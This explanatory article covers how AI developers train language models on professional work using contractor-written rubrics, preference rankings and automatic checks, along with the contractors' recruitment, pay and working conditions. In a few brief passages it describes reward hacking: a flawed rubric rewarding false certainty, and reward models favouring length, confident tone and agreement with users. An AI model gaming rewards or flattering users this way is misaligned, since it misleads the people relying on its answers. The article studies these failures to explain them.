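# Teaching AI models professional judgement with human-written rubrics

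## Why a memo cannot be checked like code

AI developers use human-written rubrics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the work of lawyers, bankers, consultants, doctors and other professionals. They use rubrics because much professional work has no automatic test of whether it is right. Data companies recruit people from these occupations as contractors. Each contractor takes self-contained pieces of a larger job, called micro-tasks, that can be finished in minutes or hours. For each micro-task, the contractor writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring any answer. Models attempt the task, a grader scores their answers against the rubric, and developers use the scores to train the models further.

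Programmers can often check code by running it. A programmer who asks a model for a function that counts the working days between two dates can write down twenty pairs of dates with the correct counts, run the function on all of them, and see within a second where it fails. An employer who asks for a memo on holding a departing engineer in California to a non-compete clause has no comparable test. Software can confirm that the memo runs to two pages and that the statutes it cites exist, but whether the advice is sound depends on which state's law governs the contract, which facts the writer noticed, and what the employer stands to lose by making a threat.

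### Training by score

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It can then continue a document but can't reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, built on that base model, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. The work of turning the first model into the second is called post-training.

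In some post-training, the model learns to reproduce, word by word, answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers of its own to a prompt, and each answer receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. This method doesn't require a perfect memo for the model to copy, but it does require a score that ranks the model's better attempts above its worse ones.

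Scoring an answer during training has to take little human time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt. A single pass through their 20,000 medical prompts yields 320,000 answers, and no panel of doctors could read them as fast as the training run produces them. Developers therefore need a way to apply a limited amount of human judgement to a very large number of answers. They mostly use a person's choice between answers, an automatic check, or a rubric.

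### Choosing the better of two answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set the pattern for the first of these in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and then rank outputs from the models. Such rankings are preference data, which record which of two or more answers is better. (A person can make the choice directly, or a developer can derive it from rubric scores.) The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and then ran reinforcement learning with its output as the reward. People made tens of thousands of judgements once, and the reward model could then score answers nobody had read. Contractors preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

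An experienced employment lawyer may see at once that one memo is safe to send and another is not, but struggle to say why. Philosophers and researchers who study expertise call this tacit knowledge, meaning what a skilled person can do or recognise but cannot fully state. A preference comparison can capture some of this knowledge because the lawyer only has to choose the better memo, without explaining the choice.

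A preference comparison records which memo won but not why. If memo A won because it spotted that the contract names Delaware law, but was also longer, a reward model can just as easily learn to favor length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of such errors, names several features that tend to draw higher scores from models trained on preferences: length, lists and other formatting, jargon, agreement with the user's stated opinions, and broad statements that touch on everything without committing to anything. Each plausibly correlates with quality in the training data, so a model can learn to reward it in place of quality. A confident tone is another such feature. The French government runs compar:IA, a public site where people compare chatbots, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that longer, more confident answers may win there over cautious ones when the information in both is about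 equally good. It adds that some voters may not read both answers.

How much people favour longer answers is debatable. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. Preferring a longer answer is not always a mistake either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want the detail, and sometimes ask for it. But even a modest preference for length in the data can do damage, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers earlier findings that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. It also reports that when researchers tried to remove length from the reward, the reward models became less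 accurate overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people did favour the longer answer. Length is partly a sign of quality and partly a distraction, and a choice between two answers, with no reasons given, cannot separate the two.

Who chooses between the memos also matters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A layperson comparing two employment memos can judge little beyond how they read. Hiring lawyers to choose solves that problem, but their reasons still go unrecorded.

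### Answers a program can check

A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes, such as running code or matching a known answer, so a person doesn't have to choose between responses during training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their model earned a reward only when a program confirmed that its answer was correct. They used the method for school and competition mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints. On their largest model, this last stage of training raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3.

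Automatic checks are attractive because they give no credit for good prose. A fluent wrong answer to an equation gets the same zero as a clumsy one. But the checks can err. A broken program can pass every test its author thought of, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe checkers that accept wrong answers as well as checkers that reject correct ones.

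The larger problem for professional work is that automatic checks cover only part of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where verifiable rewards apply: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can settle, and games. A developer could check the arithmetic in a valuation model or the citations in a legal brief, and could even compare a memo's conclusion with a known correct one. These checks would still miss many faults. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, found that models frequently made inaccurate judgements or reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A client who acts on a memo needs the reasoning as well as the conclusion, because the facts may change.

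### Scoring against a written list

A rubric tries to recover the reasons that a preference choice throws away. It consists of criteria, statements that a grader marks as met or not met, and each criterion carries a weight, the points it adds to the score or subtracts from it when the answer meets it. For the non-compete memo, a lawyer might write four:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that California law voids most employee non-compete clauses | +9 |
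| Asks whether the contract names another state's law | +5 |
| Raises trade-secret law as another way to protect the employer | +3 |
| Advises the employer to threaten the engineer with enforcement | −8 |

The rubric score is the points an answer earns divided by the maximum possible, here 17. A memo that meets the first and third criteria scores 12 out of 17, or about 0.71. If it also recommends the threat, its score drops to 4 out of 17, or about 0.24, however well it is written. Anyone who looks at the marks can see what went wrong.

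Contractors may also write a reference answer, which is an ideal response to the task. Data companies often call it a golden answer. Graders can compare other responses with it, and rubric writers can draw criteria from it. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics from reference answers, so a rubric in the research literature was not necessarily written by a professional.

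Training needs hundreds of thousands of grades, which usually come from a judge model, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human grader. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a verifiable reward, such as a unit test, is formally a rubric with a single criterion and a weight of one. But a judge model's grades lack the certainty of a unit test, because deciding whether a memo "raises trade-secret law" in any useful sense takes reading. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics' strong dependence on the quality of the checker as a drawback. *Autorubric* (2026) similarly notes that rubric rewards are interpretable but that a program cannot verify them deterministically.

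A rubric also gives no credit for a good point that the lawyer who wrote it did not anticipate. Tacit knowledge is especially hard to include, because a lawyer who could recognize the better of two memos must instead describe what would make it better before either is written. Rubrics make the grading criteria clear, but it is unclear how much professional judgement those criteria can capture.

### From choices to rubrics

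Preference choices dominated post-training after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the idea of training on written standards is about as old. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace it to Constitutional AI and Rule Based Rewards. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, a model's feedback followed the same fixed set of principles for every prompt. Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method, turned written rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour. The rubrics that spread later were specific to a task, so one for a non-compete memo is of no use for a discharge summary.

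According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), rubrics served mainly to evaluate models up to 2023, guided training loosely in 2023 and 2024, and became reward signals in 2025 and 2026. The actual history is less tidy, as Constitutional AI shows, but the overall trend matches what researchers were writing at the time. In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues still called rubrics underexplored as rewards for this kind of training. A year later the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used them to train a flagship model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which had needed extensive human annotation, with rubric-guided data and a model that judges answers. That judge is the model being trained, which gets better at judging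 as it gets better at answering.

DeepSeek's report is one company's account of its own work. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still treats preference tuning as one of the main methods of post-training, used largely for style and human tastes that are hard to quantify. The shift towards rubrics is clearest for open-ended work in which an answer can be wrong in substance and no program can detect the error.

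### The same rubric as test and as training signal

Many of the best-known professional rubrics began as tests. HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, by Chen and colleagues' count. PRBench has 1,100 legal and financial tasks with 19,356 criteria. In a test, graders apply the rubric to a finished model and publish the score without changing the model. The same rubric can also be used in training, where the algorithm uses the score to change the model.

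A bad criterion in a test misstates a score by a few points, but in training the model learns to meet it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an example from a set of questions that the available evidence could not answer, where an honest response would have said so. A language model had written the rubric, and one criterion, on preventive treatment, gave full credit for the answer "0.0%" because it took an absence of trials to mean a probability of zero. A model trained on that rubric would earn its reward by stating a false certainty. The rubric would therefore encourage reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the work.

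Using one rubric for both training and testing also spoils the test, just as an exam loses its value once students have practised on its marking scheme. Developers therefore keep some tasks out of training. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and kept another 1,000 for testing. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 of their tasks but keep a separate private set to catch later models that may have seen the public ones. *Autorubric* split 402 prompts into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation, but used the validation prompts both to choose the best version of the model and to report its improvement, which is a weaker test than using untouched tasks.

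Testing a model on separate tasks keeps it from benefiting from the exact criteria it trained on, but the training and test tasks still have things in common. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's training rubrics belonged to the same project as those who wrote its test rubrics and followed the same conventions about what deserves points. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that testing within HealthBench amplified their method's gains. A higher score on the held-out prompts could mean that the model got better at medicine or that it got better at giving answers that suit HealthBench.

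## How contractors produce a graded task

A lawyer who writes a rubric for a non-compete memo typically works for a data company, which recruits the lawyer, divides the task among several people and sells the result to an AI developer for training. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, reconstructs this process from interviews with more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Many of those quoted worked for Mercor, which was founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it changed its business to supply them. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviews like these can show how companies organise the work and what can go wrong with it, but not how often it goes wrong.

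### Recruitment and screening

Clients ask data companies for people from particular occupations. OpenAI, for instance, used former investment bankers to train models in entry-level Wall Street work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). Data companies find such people largely through LinkedIn and their existing contractors. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor pays $250 for a successful referral.

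Dzieza reports that Katya, a former freelance journalist, answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and ended up on Mercor's site, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera. It seemed to have read her résumé and asked specific questions about it. Contrary Research describes Mercor's interviewer as a structured 20-minute video assessment, which the founders built in 2023 when they could no longer match people to jobs by hand. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, told the interviewer about one of her cases, and it asked her to say more about the parent. According to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, she was used to such pointed questions from her human supervisors.

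Follow-up questions can reveal whether an applicant has done the job, but they are a weaker test of whether the applicant can write down what good work looks like. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that the AI interviewers on these platforms also count filler words and words per minute, which have even less to do with writing a rubric. It adds that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, and that people with doctorates who failed to get contracts could see no pattern in who was accepted.

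Successful applicants sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. Onboarding can be brief. Katya joined a Slack channel (a group chat) for a project that hundreds of people had already started. For her next project, she learned by email on a Sunday evening that the introductory call would start in 45 minutes.

### Writing the request, the answer and the rubric

On Katya's first project, contractors wrote a prompt someone might send to a chatbot, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours. On other projects, one person writes the rubric first, and another then writes a reference answer to fit it. The order could matter, because a lawyer who has just finished a memo will tend to list that memo's virtues, including some that another equally good memo would lack.

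A realistic request usually needs supporting documents. Kozak's team writes requests about fictional social-work cases. In one, the model must prepare the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The file contains notes from interviews with the parents and the pupil, a review of the pupil's school records, and a medical report. This task covers the part of social work that can be done from documents. Kozak attributes about 70 per cent of effective social work to its human side, such as listening to people and connecting with them.

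### Finding a task the model fails

Some clients pay only for tasks that their current model can't do, since a model learns little from tasks on which it already gets full marks. Contractors call these tasks stumpers. The contractor tries a request on the model, reads the answer, and keeps changing the request until the model fails.

A retail expert who spoke to Dzieza tried to stump models by asking for inventory-management dashboards, and found it much harder than it sounds. Models fail in odd places, so one that can answer advanced physics questions may still tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. Finding such gaps takes time and imagination as well as professional expertise, such as a lawyer's knowledge of employment law.

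Choosing tasks this way over-represents whatever the current model is bad at, and a request reworked to make a model fail may no longer resemble anything a client would ask. If the same contractor writes the request and the rubric, that person also decides what counts as failure, and one harsh or mistaken criterion can make a good answer fail. The contractor is paid when the model fails and so has little incentive to correct such a criterion, which means a reviewer has to catch it.

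Contractors also run out of questions that stump the models. One contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had written rubrics steadily for a year when, in late 2025, the models began finding the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, his colleagues' output fell too, and the project ended. Dzieza writes that the experts' know-how "had been extracted." A narrower explanation is that the models had become good at finding papers, so questions that depended on obscure ones no longer stumped them. That would be weak evidence that the models had acquired a linguist's judgement.

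### Dividing the work

Dzieza found that data companies often divide the work on a task among several people. For the non-compete memo, one lawyer might write the rubric and a second might grade it. Others would use the rubric to mark the model's drafts, and someone else would write the reference answer. Another contractor might record the reasoning behind that answer, step by step, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The industry calls this record a reasoning trace, and the model can learn from it how to approach a similar task.

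Kozak's project has a similar structure. Her team of 40 writes the requests, a second team reviews the model's responses, and a third adds information about the training process. She believes hundreds of people work on the project. Some graders are people whose usual job is to judge text. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes AI companies looking for people to do essentially editorial work, deciding whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

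Dividing the work lets a company hire for each step separately and have a second person check the first lawyer's criteria. But a grader who never speaks to the author has only the rubric's wording to go on, and may award the trade-secret points to an answer that mentions trade secrets only in passing.

CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel, a data company with a network of tens of thousands of specialists, has experts devise the tasks and rubrics and uses AI for much of the quality checking. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, who described the process to Reuters, expects that for the foreseeable future all data of value to AI developers will involve some human input and also need automated methods. Ratner has a commercial interest in that view because Snorkel sells both, but his description suggests that a rubric called "human-written" may have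 been drafted by a person and checked by AI.

The data company then delivers a batch of tasks and pauses the project while the developer checks how the batch affects the model. The developer may order more, ask for something slightly different, or go to another supplier. If a developer that asked for chemists now wants only organic chemists, the other contractors leave the project. The contractors know the developer only as "the client" and the project only by a codename.

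### Inventing a company

A lawyer at a real firm rarely gets all the relevant facts in one message. The clause naming Delaware law might be in an attachment to an old email, and the engineer's departure date in somebody's calendar. To recreate these conditions in its tasks, Mercor runs projects it calls world-building. It assembles a group of lawyers, consultants, bankers, teachers or human-resources managers, gives them email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and tells them to role-play a team in their own profession. They produce a hundred or more documents about a corporate undertaking. In Dzieza's example, a fictional mining company is deciding whether to enter the data-centre business.

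One worker described spending several 16-hour days writing slide decks, meeting notes and financial forecasts. The documents then went to a second team, which used them to write requests meant to stump a model working inside the invented company, along with new rubrics and reference answers. Contractors saw references to "Management Consulting World No. 133," so there may be hundreds of such settings.

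Mercor has also bought software for this purpose. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that it had acquired Deeptune, a start-up backed by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents (models that carry out work using software) can practise. He also argues that professional work depends partly on how a specific company does a task, given its systems, policies and standards. An invented company has only the policies that its creators thought to write down, and tired people working to a deadline will probably leave out much of the mess that makes real files hard to use. A simulated office can test whether a model finds the Delaware clause, but it is less likely to include the half-remembered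 promise to the engineer that nobody put in writing.

### Pay and scale

The best-known figures for pay are advertised maximums. In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. A year earlier Surge AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, offered up to $1,000 an hour for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes another Bloomberg report. Mercor's contract rates at the time ranged from $20 to $185.

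Actual earnings vary widely. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week of training AI as from 40 hours of social work. Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model in the same amount of time. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose, time limits shortened and pay fell.

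Sources for the companies' figures vary widely in quality. Foody posted Mercor's revenue on X when it raised new money in November 2026, and NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reported it alongside the valuations of two competitors. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* got its figures for Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, from two unnamed people familiar with the company's finances.

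| Company | Measure | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Experts in its network | More than 5 million | The company's own, from Foody |
| Mercor | Professionals working each week | About 30,000 | The company's own, in Dzieza |
| Mercor | Gross annualised revenue | $3 billion | The company's own, in NDTV |
| Mercor | Valuation | $20 billion | November 2026 funding round |
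| Scale AI | Graduates available | More than 700,000 | The company's own, in Dzieza |
| Scale AI | Valuation | About $29 billion | Meta's purchase of 49 per cent in June 2025 |
| Surge AI | Valuation | About $24 billion | Forbes estimate, in NDTV |
| Handshake | Gross annualised revenue from AI training | Nearly $1 billion | Two unnamed people, in The Information |

Most of the five million people Foody describes as "getting paid to train frontier AI models" can't be getting paid in an ordinary month. He put Mercor's gross sales for its latest month at $250 million, which is $50 per person before Mercor takes its share. The weekly figure of 30,000 is a better guide to the workforce, although it dates from March 2026 and the company has grown since. Slashdot's summary put Mercor's payments to professionals at over $1.5 million a day in late 2025. If about 30,000 people shared that money each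 week, they averaged roughly $350 each, less than the top advertised rate for an hour of the civil rights attorney's work. Most contractors must therefore work short hours, earn much lower rates, or both.

### How working conditions could affect the data

Dzieza and Bianet report how the work affects contractors. Neither measured whether the resulting rubrics were worse, for example by comparing tasks that contractors wrote under generous and tight time limits. The effects on the data are therefore inferences from how contractors said they worked, though some are fairly direct.

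Time limits are the clearest case. The retail expert's target for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Victoria, a communications specialist who spoke to Bianet, saw a client cut the time for each task while the platform withheld pay for any that ran over. Dzieza traces much of this to the way developers buy data. When a developer changes its instructions and tasks take longer than the data company estimated, the company cuts pay or rushes workers to keep to its price. Rubric writers under time pressure can most easily skip work that nobody sees, such as checking whether a statute is still in force or testing the rubric on a bad answer to see whether the answer fails.

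Monitoring makes the pressure worse and may also hide it. Mercor's contractors run a program called Insightful, which tracks their activity to the second, and the company may deduct pay for time the program flags as unproductive. Chris, a television producer, feared being fired for working too slowly, so he switched the program off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid after he passed the target time. If many people do this, the company's records will understate how long tasks take, and managers could use those records to set the next target.

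Data companies say they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI, which all of them forbid. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, whose story Mint carried, that the company had caught some contractors using it. The retail expert also broke the rule. As her time shrank, she turned Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

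Dzieza mentions the danger of model collapse, the gradual decline of models that train on AI-generated data, though this may overstate the harm in her case. An expert can use a chatbot to help find a hard question and still decide what a good answer is, and Gunjal and colleagues reported gains from rubrics that they knew language models had mostly written. But a developer that pays for a retail expert's criteria and unknowingly gets a chatbot's will treat them as evidence of what professionals value, and may test its model against them.

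Secrecy and confusion could also damage the work in less obvious ways. Managers never told Katya what her first project was for. A lawyer weighting criteria for the non-compete memo needs to know who will read it, because a company's general counsel wants the choice-of-law problem in detail and a small employer mainly needs to hear that the clause is probably void. Chris said contractors who asked for guidance might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the caption "Use your judgment." On Victoria's project, the rubrics changed constantly and team leaders rarely answered questions. Two careful lawyers on a project like that could easily write to different standards within the same batch.

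When a project is cancelled, its contractors lose the benefit of what they have learned. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and never resumed. A senior employee at a major data company told Dzieza that developers don't keep the companies informed either, so a purchase can fall through and leave a thousand trained people without work. Confidentiality agreements then prevent those people from describing their experience to their next employer, so a good rubric writer may start again alongside beginners.

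Mercor's spokesperson Heidi Hagberg replied that this is project-based contract work, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. The company also told the Wall Street Journal that many of its experts feel a responsibility to put their knowledge into the models so the results are accurate and thoughtful. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, accusing it of wrongly treating them as independent contractors. Scale AI agreed in April to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification and invasive screen monitoring, according to Bianet, and Surge AI faces similar claims about employment status and pay.

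Bianet also cites research led from Utrecht University that links unpredictable work on such platforms to anxiety and burnout. The researchers mainly studied low-paid crowdwork on simpler tasks, so Bianet's claim that the same dynamics hold for lawyers and doctors is plausible but goes beyond that research. The researchers measured distress, which doesn't show whether rubrics get worse, because an anxious contractor might write a careless rubric or might work unpaid into the night to get it right, as Chris did.

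Data companies have a commercial reason to keep standards up, since a developer can try a batch on its model and switch suppliers if the results disappoint. Katya suspected that Mercor was looking for the lowest pay it could offer "without jeopardizing the data," which would imply that someone was monitoring quality. Trying a batch on a model would reveal whether it taught the model nothing, but could easily miss that it taught the wrong thing if the test rubrics came from the same project.

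## How a rubric is written

Most commercial rubrics are confidential, as are the instructions given to the people who write them. Outsiders know about the process mainly from researchers who commissioned rubrics for tests and then described how professionals wrote them. The fullest description for law and finance accompanies PRBench, which Scale AI published in November 2025. Scale sells this kind of work to AI developers, and PRBench advertises its contractors' abilities, so it probably received more care than an ordinary batch of training tasks.

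### The rules for PRBench

Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers all had a JD (the American graduate law degree) or a foreign equivalent. Finance contributors needed a master's degree, a CFA charter (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. The contributors wrote only about topics they knew, and took their questions from their own work or from what clients asked them. In about 30 per cent of the tasks, the contributor first exchanged several messages with a model, and the rubric covers only the model's final answer.

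For each task, the author wrote between 10 and 30 criteria and gave each a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, leaving out zero. Scale set these rules:

- Every criterion must be correct.
- No two criteria may cover the same point, because an answer would then lose marks twice for one mistake.
- Together, the criteria must cover everything a perfect answer would contain.
- Each criterion tests one thing.
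- Most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it.
- It must contain all the information a grader needs to mark it.

Authors didn't choose a number straight away. They first picked one of six levels of severity, each with its own range of weights.

| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the answer fails to address the question |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the answer clearly better, but an answer could be acceptable without it |
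| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | A useful extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A small fault or an irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A serious error in an answer that is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | An error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

Akyürek and colleagues argue that this order makes the weights more consistent. That seems plausible, since two lawyers are more likely to agree that a point is essential than that it deserves a weight of exactly nine.

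Each criterion also belongs to one of 11 categories. Law and finance share four of them. "Handling uncertainty" covers stating assumptions, asking the client for missing facts, and explaining how the advice would change if the facts were different. "Practical utility" covers next steps, checklists and other guidance the client can act on. "Supplemental insight" covers relevant exceptions and defences that the client didn't ask about. "Instruction following" includes writing for the right reader, whether a lawyer or a layperson. Law has four more categories, including legal accuracy and the application of law to the facts. Finance has three more, including one for showing formulas and data so that another professional could reproduce the work.

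A second expert then reviewed and edited the task and sent comments to its author. An automated check looked for criteria that broke the rules, and reviewers read a random sample by hand. Finally, an expert who had not written the task marked each criterion as justified or not, and accepted 93.9 per cent of them. This last check was better at catching bad criteria than at finding missing ones, because the expert judged criteria already written.

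The paper's sample rubrics show how hard the rules are to follow. One task concerns a bank that needs enough liquid assets to survive a market shock. A criterion worth 10 points requires the answer to state four separate steps, so an answer that states only three earns none of the 10 points. Two other criteria in the same rubric are labelled "important" but have weights of 8 and 9, above the limit for that level. Another task concerns a New Hampshire man who faces a felony charge for recording a police officer. Four of its criteria reward versions of the argument that the officer could not expect privacy. One good paragraph could earn points under all four, though a criminal lawyer might defend the distinctions between them.

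### An invented example: the employment memo

Suppose a US employer asks its lawyer whether it may legally dismiss an employee who filed an internal discrimination complaint last week, and wants the reply to begin with the answer. Federal law forbids employers from punishing workers for such complaints, so the dismissal could be illegal even if the complaint is unfounded. The rubric below is also invented, and is shorter than any in PRBench.

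| | Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identifies the risk that dismissing the employee now would be illegal retaliation | Application of law to the facts | +10 |
| B | Advises the employer to wait until it has reviewed its records before deciding whether to dismiss her | Handling uncertainty | +6 |
| C | States the deadline for filing a federal discrimination charge: generally 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law | Procedural correctness | +5 |
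| D | Lists at least three documents to gather, such as appraisals, earlier warnings and messages about dismissing her | Practical utility | +3 |
| E | Opens with the conclusion | Instruction following | +2 |
| F | Cites a court case that does not exist | Legal accuracy | −8 |

Criterion B might have started as "Gives sensible advice about timing." One grader would pass a memo that told the employer to proceed carefully, while another would fail any memo that didn't clearly tell the employer to wait. The lawyer who wrote the criterion has to decide which grader is right. She might then try "Advises the employer to wait, review its records and speak to the employee's manager." That is clearer, but a memo that gave two of the three pieces of advice would earn nothing. She moves the conversation with the manager into its own criterion or drops it, but keeps the waiting and the review together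 because a delay with no purpose doesn't help the employer. In rewording the criterion, she has also settled a question of substance, deciding that the employer has to wait and that caution is not enough.

A criterion has to include the facts a grader needs to apply it. "States the correct deadline" would be enough for an employment lawyer but not for a grader who doesn't know the deadline, so criterion C gives the figures. If the lawyer writes the wrong figures, or the law changes, the grader will mark down every memo that states the correct ones.

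Criterion F breaks the same rule, and it is hard to see how to fix it. Nobody can list every case a model might make up, so the grader has to look up each citation. The New Hampshire rubric deducts points for naming one particular case. A grader can check that in seconds, but the criterion only catches an error the author expected.

The lawyer could also have reversed F by awarding 8 points for citing no invented cases. The maximum score would then rise from 26 to 34, and a blank page would score 8. PRBench avoids this by writing every criterion as a check for something present in the answer, whether good or bad. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrased common mistakes as things to avoid, and added points when the answer avoided them.

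### Who writes the criteria, and how much each one counts

Three other sets of rubrics cover professional work in similar detail. HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations, is the largest, and PRBench's scoring formula comes from it. *ProfBench*, by Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), describes a much smaller set in science and business that the chip-maker Nvidia commissioned. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, by Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), presents a set produced by Mercor as a measure of economically valuable work.

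| Set | Fields | Authors | Tasks | Criteria | Average per task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | 262 | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 | Positive and negative |
| PRBench | Law, finance | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 | −10 to +10 |
| APEX | Law, banking, consulting, primary care | 76 | 200 | 5,818 | 29.1 | None: every criterion counts the same |
| ProfBench | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | 38 | 80 | 2,448 | 30.6 | 1 to 4 |

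ProfBench, by Wang and colleagues, gave its rubric writers the most time. One person spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing the request and the rubric and then marking three models' answers. The retail expert who spoke to Dzieza had three and a half hours per task by the end of her project. ProfBench also limited each person to five tasks, banned language models at every stage, and required a written justification for each criterion. Reviewers still marked 41.4 per cent of its criteria as needing improvement at some point.

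Wang and colleagues reasonably present that figure as a sign of high standards, but it also suggests that experienced professionals often can't write a usable criterion at the first attempt, even with plenty of time. Some weak criteria still got through, such as one about style that reads "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use," which two graders could easily apply differently. By contrast, a criterion from a chemistry task requires the molecular weight rounded to one decimal place, which leaves graders no room to disagree.

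Mercor gave APEX candidates who did well in an interview a paid assessment of one to two hours in writing requests and rubrics. Those who passed listed the three to five most common tasks in their jobs, and Mercor used the lists to guide what they wrote. Contributors started 300 requests, and reviewers approved 200 of them. Contributors and reviewers disagreed most in medicine, which also had the longest rubrics, with an average of 36 criteria compared with 20 in investment banking.

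APEX doesn't weight its criteria, which makes its rubrics simpler to write but means that minor and important criteria count equally. Its sample legal task concerns the copyright in a dead musician's albums. An answer earns one mark for being laid out as a legal memorandum and one mark for concluding that the copyright first belonged to the musician, which is much of what the client needs to know. No criterion subtracts marks, so an answer could meet many criteria while also making false claims. Fennelly and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no systematic evidence of it when they read high-scoring answers.

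They also wanted short rubrics, because they thought a long, badly built list of criteria encourages long answers. PRBench required rubrics to cover every aspect of a perfect answer. Both aims are sensible, but a lawyer can't fully satisfy both. Each criterion she adds to the employment rubric for a useful extra encourages a longer memo, and the employer wanted a quick answer.

### What the rules cost

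Splitting a judgement into separate points has advantages. *Autorubric* cites evidence that graders who assess several qualities together tend to confuse them, or let a strong impression of one affect how they assess the rest. With separate marks, a developer can also see which criteria graders apply inconsistently. But adding up the marks treats the points as independent.

A memo that explains the retaliation risk and then advises the employer to dismiss the employee that afternoon earns all 10 points for criterion A. The warning arguably makes the advice worse, since the employer would now be taking the risk knowingly. The lawyer could add a criterion that subtracts 10 points for recommending immediate dismissal, but the memo would then lose both those 10 points and the 6 for criterion B for a single mistake. The rule against overlap is meant to prevent this.

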